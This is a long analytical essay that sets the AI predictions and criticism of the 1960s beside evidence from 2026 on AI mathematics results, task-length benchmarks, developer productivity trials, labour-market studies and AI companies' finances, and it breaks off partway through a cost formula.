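In 2016 Muehlhauser considered what he would have believed at the time. He thought he might well have been swept up in the excitement if he had spent fewer than 15 hours reading and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours and a serious aim, such as advising a major funder, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky. He was more confident of this for the years after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

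He gave several reasons to doubt this. When he read Dreyfus, he already knew how the next fifty years had turned out. In 1965 he might have found the arguments persuasive but assumed they contained a technical mistake, because the experts dismissed them. He might also never have opened the paper, since a philosopher who had studied Heidegger was an unlikely guide to computing. Even in 2016 he expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the original. People in the 1960s also had less reason to distrust experts' long-range forecasts, because most of the research on how badly such forecasts perform came later.

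The people who did investigate AI at the time provide a better test than this thought experiment. Bar-Hillel and Lighthill both spent far more than 40 hours on the question and ended up sceptical. But a study group on the Air Force's research needs, which Licklider cited in 1960, had estimated that machines alone would be doing "much thinking or problem solving of military significance" by about 1980. That is less than human-level intelligence, but the estimate was still far too optimistic. Licklider was more careful and wrote that the period when people and computers would work as partners might last 10 years or 500.

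First impressions could mislead. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder to him and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

Muehlhauser's 40 hours is a guess, and these cases can't confirm it. They do suggest that a careful reader had a good chance of finding the necessary information, though even a group that studied the question could get the date wrong.

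Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were nearly as impressed by Dreyfus as Muehlhauser was, judging his 1965 predictions remarkably accurate and often right for the right reasons, especially on the ambiguity of language. But they thought people in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible, because he had no expertise in AI, contradicted those who did, and based most of his case on his own judgement. In his favour, he knew the research well, and much of what he wrote about human thinking could be tested. They concluded that AI researchers should at least have become less certain and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

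An official in 1965 could have given more weight to the claims that were easy to check, such as the date of Pappus's proof or the missing theorems in number theory, and less to Dreyfus's theory of consciousness. This is more realistic than expecting an official to choose Dreyfus over the whole field. A critic who always predicts failure will be right whenever a forecast fails, so one correct verdict is little evidence of insight.

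### "Not with these methods" and "never"

Several critics combined a sound judgement of current methods with a much larger claim about what machines could ever do.

| Critic | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel | Nobody would soon build high-quality automatic translation | No imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example |
| Shannon | Machines smarter than people were a long way off | Pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer |
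| Pierce | Optimists could not say how long their predictions would take | Good speech recognition needs a speaker's understanding |
| Dreyfus | Hand-written programs would stall on ambiguity and relevance | Digital computers could not go far beyond their 1965 level in chess or translation |

Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961, relied almost entirely on claims about what machines could never do. He argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. As Muehlhauser points out, Taube never explained why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. Taube also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that programs had learned to play checkers. Simon's forecast turned out to be wrong, but Taube's arguments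 were not good reasons to reject it.

Dreyfus is harder to classify because he used "digital computer" loosely. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus usually meant a digital computer programmed with symbolic methods, and on that reading much of his critique still stands. But in 1967 Dreyfus wrote that he was not denying that some computer might be intelligent, since the brain was one, only that "a certain kind of computer: the digital computer" might be. Papert was entitled to take him at his word, and taken literally Dreyfus was wrong, because digital computers now beat everyone at chess and translate newspapers.

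The distinction matters again because people have started quoting Dreyfus against current AI, as Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes. His best arguments were about programs whose rules people had written by hand. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted that tradition with a rival one that used computers to model the brain and relied on learning and statistics. They traced the split back to the 1950s, and today's systems belong mainly to the rival tradition.

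## Whether 2020s AI succeeds only under test conditions

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. They then train it on tasks, adjusting the weights to make successful approaches more likely. They don't enter facts about blocks or chemistry by hand. A single trained model can translate Russian, write software and prove theorems, whereas in the 1960s researchers had to write a new program to move from algebra word problems to intelligence-test puzzles.

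This removes one objection to the old demonstrations, that each program worked only in the domain its author had described for it. But a model might still do well only when a task resembles its training data or has a clear right answer, which much ordinary work lacks. As with SAINT and SHRDLU, the best evidence comes from problems the builders did not make up.

### Open problems in mathematics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2025 essay, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. Unsolved mathematics problems test this fairly directly, because the training data cannot contain solutions nobody had found.

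In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, either alone or with people who relied on them heavily. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. djbinder calls the change unprecedented in the history of science.

In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. Lighthill himself studied fluids, and by McCarthy's account he thought it was time to give up on turbulence.

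On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete machine-checkable proof in Lean. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, so nobody guided the model through each argument.

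The model therefore made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. Mathematicians had not solved any of these problems, so the low success rate is less of a weakness than it would be on an exam. Outsiders can also calculate the rate. They could not do so for SHRDLU, because Winograd published one dialogue and no count of the sentences that failed.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. One might expect them to be the majority, since a fast computer search may find an exception and a single exception refutes a general claim.

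Some of the ideas came from the literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a manifold (a geometric object) with an object from another branch of mathematics. Mathematicians also apply known techniques to new problems, so this hardly counts against the model, but the proofs did depend on what people had already written.

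The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It states that certain zeros of a function, which all lie in a vertical strip, sit exactly on the strip's centre line. One of OpenAI's October proofs ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver. Human experts have since worked through this proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. He released it as about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports.

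Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In an earlier attempt, Anthropic writes, a staff member simply challenged Claude to try the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a benchmark of 50 open problems, credits a solution to AI only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It declined to do so for one joint solution whose human authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might fail that rule too, but most of the 372 October results would probably pass.

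Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem has therefore come true, 59 years after its deadline. But mathematics, like a table of toy blocks, is completely defined, so no unstated fact about the world can spoil a correct proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. Evidence about AI's performance on less clearly defined work has to come from elsewhere.

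### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the model may take much less.

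In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By March METR estimated its successor's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

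METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's range. Simon and Minsky made the opposite error, expecting faster progress than occurred.

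The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for it to fail. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. Timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and cost more than a million dollars.

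The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a large systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The recalculation could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

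It is also unclear how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This is a reason not to read too much into the early part of the trend, but all recent progress has been in the harder range.

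### Work that nobody designed as a test

METR's original tasks all came from software engineering or research, which its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls an important limitation. Even within software, a test can differ a lot from actual work.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, uses real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on each fix. According to Epoch AI's page on it, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which is called contamination, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody could tell from a high score how well a model would handle a new problem.

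OpenAI has since measured its agents on the research tasks that its staff give them. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best models have about the same success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person a work week.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the METR trend would imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long for the same models. He attributes the difference to a selection effect. People who build a benchmark need tasks that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work.

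The size of the gap is open to dispute. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons. The companies' staff may also have given the models impossible tasks, an objection Naam himself discusses, or tasks the staff were stuck on. Still, Faisal reports that OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

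This gap is much smaller than the one the 1960s programs faced. SHRDLU could do nothing outside its domain, whereas these agents complete nearly half of some three-hour research tasks that nobody wrote with them in mind. More worryingly, Naam found that the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn, because horizons on real work grew more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest. Four months at one or two companies is a short record, but if this continued for another year, METR's trend would be a poor guide to what AI can do in an office.

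### Whether small errors add up

Long tasks might defeat language models in a different way from the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair a mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. If the error rate per step is a small number $\varepsilon$, the model has an even chance of completing about

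$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

This is a much smaller obstacle than the growth of a search. With a computer a thousand times faster, an exhaustive search of chess reaches only about two steps further ahead, whereas a model that makes a thousandth as many errors can do tasks a thousand times as long.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's early data in a 2025 paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

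$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about 0.014 times. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. An employer who needs near-certainty would therefore get much less from it than they might expect from the 40-hour figure.

The table compares Ord's rule with two sets of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's agents follows from the rule, assuming that 46% is their success rate on a three-hour task.

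| System and tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's tasks | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents, employees' tasks | About 2 hours 40 minutes | 52 minutes | 16 minutes |

The rule works well for METR's tasks and badly for OpenAI's. If OpenAI's agents failed at a constant rate and had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, they would complete 8% of three-hour tasks, but they completed 46%. They fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would at a constant rate. An accumulation of small errors would not produce this pattern. Some requests are probably hard for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague goal or missing information. The ability to carry out more steps without error would not help with those.

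Models can also repair mistakes, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 17 million lines, is an extreme case. With one unrepaired error per million lines, a proof that long would contain no errors about once in 24 million attempts. But Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so whoever is writing the proof can try again before building on it.

Without a checker, the results are mixed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer immediately. When it could reason before each answer, Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. But prompting models to reconsider can lead them to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

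Developers can also try to lower the error rate by training bigger models. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as its developers spend more on training. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in 2020, that a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, depends on the computing used to train it, C, roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

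The improvement is appealing because it is steady and predictable over a huge range. But ten times the computing cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much.

If that were the only route to longer tasks, progress would have stopped. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a 40-hour week is a 22-fold increase, so under Ord's rule the error rate must have halved more than four times. At a million times the computing per halving, this would have required more than $10^{24}$ times as much computing, which nobody has. The comparison is loose, because loss on text and errors on tasks are different quantities, but most of the improvement must have come from somewhere else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the earlier growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improved reasoning and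 tool use.

Much of this came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks, and that source could also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and companies could no longer expand it cheaply. The horizon was then growing about tenfold a year. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same rate.

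### Whether the gains are confined to work a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the attempts. A computer can run a program or check a proof thousands of times a day, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan was wise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It found no speed-up on a fourth, a machine-learning test in which models had no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their training at that kind of test, but Epoch AI also had too little earlier data to be sure of detecting a change.

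To train a model for a new kind of work, developers build practice environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. A sceptic can add that if every occupation needs its own environments, people are again supplying what the machine needs one domain at a time, much as Minsky and Papert expected each new problem area to fill a new catalogue.

The resemblance is only partial. Winograd had to write the procedure for clearing the top of a block, whereas the builder of an environment only has to specify what counts as success, and the model works out how to achieve it. OpenAI's October results also covered most areas of mathematics, and probably nobody had prepared an environment for each. So training carries over widely within mathematics, but these results don't show whether it carries over from mathematics to, say, management. For the 1960s programs, the useful check was whether the fifth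 domain took less work than the first. AI companies could make the same check on their own environments better than any outsider.

METR's November update included two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. But Faisal reports that the best designs, from Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier. Two tests are too few to show a trend, as METR acknowledges.

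METR's results fit what OpenAI says about its laboratory. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived Dreyfus's criticism of the first-step fallacy, arguing that success on narrow tasks need not be a step towards general intelligence. That was a fair warning about systems that played one game, but it is harder to apply to a single model that proves theorems, repairs software and comes close to designing a usable evaluation. It still applies to work that depends on judgment, because METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations the models designed.

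### Robots

In 1988 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "demonstrations of limited scope" raise expectations that, in hindsight, are too high. His example was factory robots, which had proved useful but less so than start-ups had promised, because the demonstrations left out the rest of the factory. He republished the column in 2025 in *AI: great expectations*, adding a commentary in which he called generative AI and humanoid robots the two current "maelstroms of hype".

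Brooks concedes more to language models than that phrase suggests. The 1988 column mocked the Stanford professor Bernard Widrow for predicting in 1962 that people would soon use neural networks to instruct computers in English. Widrow's next machine was to have about 1,500 weights. Brooks now writes that Widrow was "directionally right" and that writing programs is one of the more consistently successful uses of language models. He still thinks the prediction was unwarranted when Widrow made it, because fulfilling it took decades more research and over a billion times as many weights.

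Robots are a good test of his view because a computer can often check whether a robot has done its job, but the room it works in isn't defined by a complete list of facts. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is evidence of breadth, because its developers had not built it to control robots, but the test still took place in a microworld, since the robot and its surroundings were simulated.

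The same month, Google DeepMind used its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models on real Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The company called it a proof of concept. If 96% is the rate per part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would leave about 20 for someone else to correct.

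## What 2020s AI costs, earns and changes at work

How much those 20 parts matter depends on the cost of finding and fixing them, and on what the factory would otherwise pay people to do the packing. ALPAC studied the Air Force's translation service in the same way, asking whether people used the output, what it cost to correct and who paid. The answers in 1966 were mostly discouraging. The answers for current AI are much better, but vary a lot with the kind of work and the worker's experience.

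### Trials with software developers

Software developers adopted AI early, and researchers have run more trials with them than with most other workers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that recruited 16 developers in early 2025. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in mature projects, where they had five years' experience on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

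Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

This was a small trial of people who knew their code very well. Earlier trials, with less experienced developers or simpler tasks, mostly found that AI helped. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, a 2026 study of two open-source projects, summarises some of them. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were 55.8% more productive at writing a small web server. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger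 gains for less experienced developers.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task by themselves. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no change in time.

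METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

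For example, suppose AI saves 10% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 60% on tasks they hold back, which make up a fifth of their work. The true saving is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, but the trial, which includes only submitted tasks, would show 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

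The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they valued it, but not that it saved them time, because developers in the first trial also liked a tool that slowed them down. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew that developers' earlier estimates had not matched measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group. An early look at people's public output also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

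Output is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed to write the code in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. If a tool cuts the time to write a feature from a week to an hour, but nobody would have spent a week on it, the company has gained a feature of modest value rather than saved a week of work.

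Most of these trials compare developers with and without AI, so they can't show whether a better model gets more done. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a November 2026 study, addresses that question and reaches the conclusion in its title. One study isn't conclusive, but the result is plausible. If writing code takes two of every five hours, even a model that wrote all of it instantly would shorten the job by at most 40%, because the developer would still have to decide what to build, talk to colleagues and review the code.

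*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of Microsoft's rollout of two agents, reports that results vary even among field experiments that assign AI at random, from no significant change in the number of code changes merged to a clear increase.

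### Other occupations

Customer support produced one of the clearest early gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,200 support agents whose company introduced in stages an assistant based on GPT-3, and compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Novices gained most, and the best agents gained little.

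ALPAC had found a similar pattern among its 23 translators, where machine output helped the slowest and held back the fastest. The METR and Copilot results also fit this pattern. This is probably because the machine gives beginners knowledge they lack, but mainly gives experts a draft to correct. A trial's average result therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit, and fewer people should know more than the machine as models improve.

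Payroll and tax records cover many more people than a trial, though they are weaker evidence of what caused a change. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and journalism, and linked their answers to official records. People who used chatbots such as ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 reported saving about 3% of their time. The economists found no effect on pay or recorded hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

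*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a larger change in the United States, but only among young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

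The American records don't show which employers used AI. The end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could explain some of the fall, although the economists still found a fall when they excluded technology companies. Employers might also have stopped hiring beginners because of what they expected AI to do. The Danish and American results are compatible, since a company can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of the people it already employs.

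All three studies ended before companies widely adopted agents that can work for hours unaided. They are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had small average effects, but weak evidence about the labour market at the end of 2026.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and lose

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked accounts and from people who saw what it told investors.

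Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to S-1 figures reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's revenue started from a larger base and grew more slowly, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, when the company had an operating loss of almost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*).

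| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of over $8 billion | $13.1 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | $6.7 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.1 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | $10 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |

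OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adjusted results usually leave out some real costs, such as paying staff in shares, which makes a company look more profitable. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of about 15% of revenue in the third quarter instead of a loss. Even on an adjusted basis, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

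Anthropic's most widely reported loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, is a poor measure of its business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, but no cash left the company.

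Computing is the biggest cost. At Anthropic, it fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The company then had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives this as the main reason it returned to an operating loss. A $2 billion charge linked to employees' charitable donations also contributed.

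Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of the year, because it has mostly rented computers from companies that pay for the chips and data centres themselves. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the seven largest of its long rental contracts at $630 billion in total, of which Anthropic must pay 70% whether or not it uses the capacity.

By November, Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at that rate. OpenAI has told investors that it will spend around $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. Both companies therefore need to grow a lot more to pay for capacity they have already promised to buy or build.

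### Who pays

ARPA and other public agencies paid for most AI research in the 1960s, and customers paid almost nothing. Today's AI companies have customers, but some of their investors are also their suppliers, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the investors' money is coming back to them as sales.

Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, rents computers to it and resells its models. If Google invests a dollar in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, Google records a dollar of sales that it funded. Anthropic does not count the investment as revenue, so this circular spending inflates suppliers' sales more than AI companies' sales. It can also inflate suppliers' profits. Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business.

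Yang Liang (2026) reported in DoNews, citing OpenAI's leaked accounts, that two of the company's main investors paid it a combined $1.17 billion in 2025. Microsoft paid $303 million and the Japanese investor SoftBank paid $867 million. Even if OpenAI counted all of this as revenue, it was only about 9% of the total. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, more than its entire revenue.

Anthropic's position is harder to work out. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of this revenue is probably not circular, because the marketplaces collect it from other businesses that use Claude. But selling this way affects how large Anthropic's revenue looks, because it counts the full price the customer pays and treats the marketplace's fee as a marketing cost, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

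Long Yue, citing a Reuters report on the draft filing, puts the fees at about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales in 2025. If that rate still applied, excluding the fees would reduce Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter by about $1.3 billion. That is too little to change the overall comparison with OpenAI, though it would narrow the gap between the two companies, as would counting OpenAI's partner sales in full.

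In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. If some of them are software start-ups that resell AI below cost, their investors are paying for part of that revenue. But roughly three quarters came from other customers, and 11,900 businesses were each spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A few companies buying from one another could not easily account for that growth.

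Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. They were real buyers, so their spending is evidence that the product works, but Anthropic cannot plan on keeping that revenue.

### Why cheaper AI does not make tasks equally cheap

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI took the scores that earlier models had reached on several benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. The fastest declines covered short periods and may not last, but even the slowest was much faster than the decline in computing prices in the 1960s, when the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every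 two years.

Better methods account for some of the fall in prices. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of the same ability to about a sixth each year. Cheaper chips, smaller models and competition have also lowered prices.

Customers' bills have not fallen nearly as fast, because many want the newest model rather than last year's at a discount. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they lowered the average bill by only about 3%. This figure leaves out savings from switching to a cheaper model, but it suggests that the price of what people buy falls much more slowly than the price of a given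 level of ability.

A newer model may also do more work on each task. Models that reason before answering produce a lot of text that the customer pays for but never reads. If the price per word falls tenfold and the model writes five times as many words, the cost of an answer only halves. Agents add costs by running programs, reading the results and trying again.

Then somebody has to check the output. Suppose each attempt costs C in computing and takes R hours to review, the reviewer costs W an hour, and a share s of attempts is good enough to use. If the customer keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost per useful result is

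$$\frac{C + WR}{s}$$

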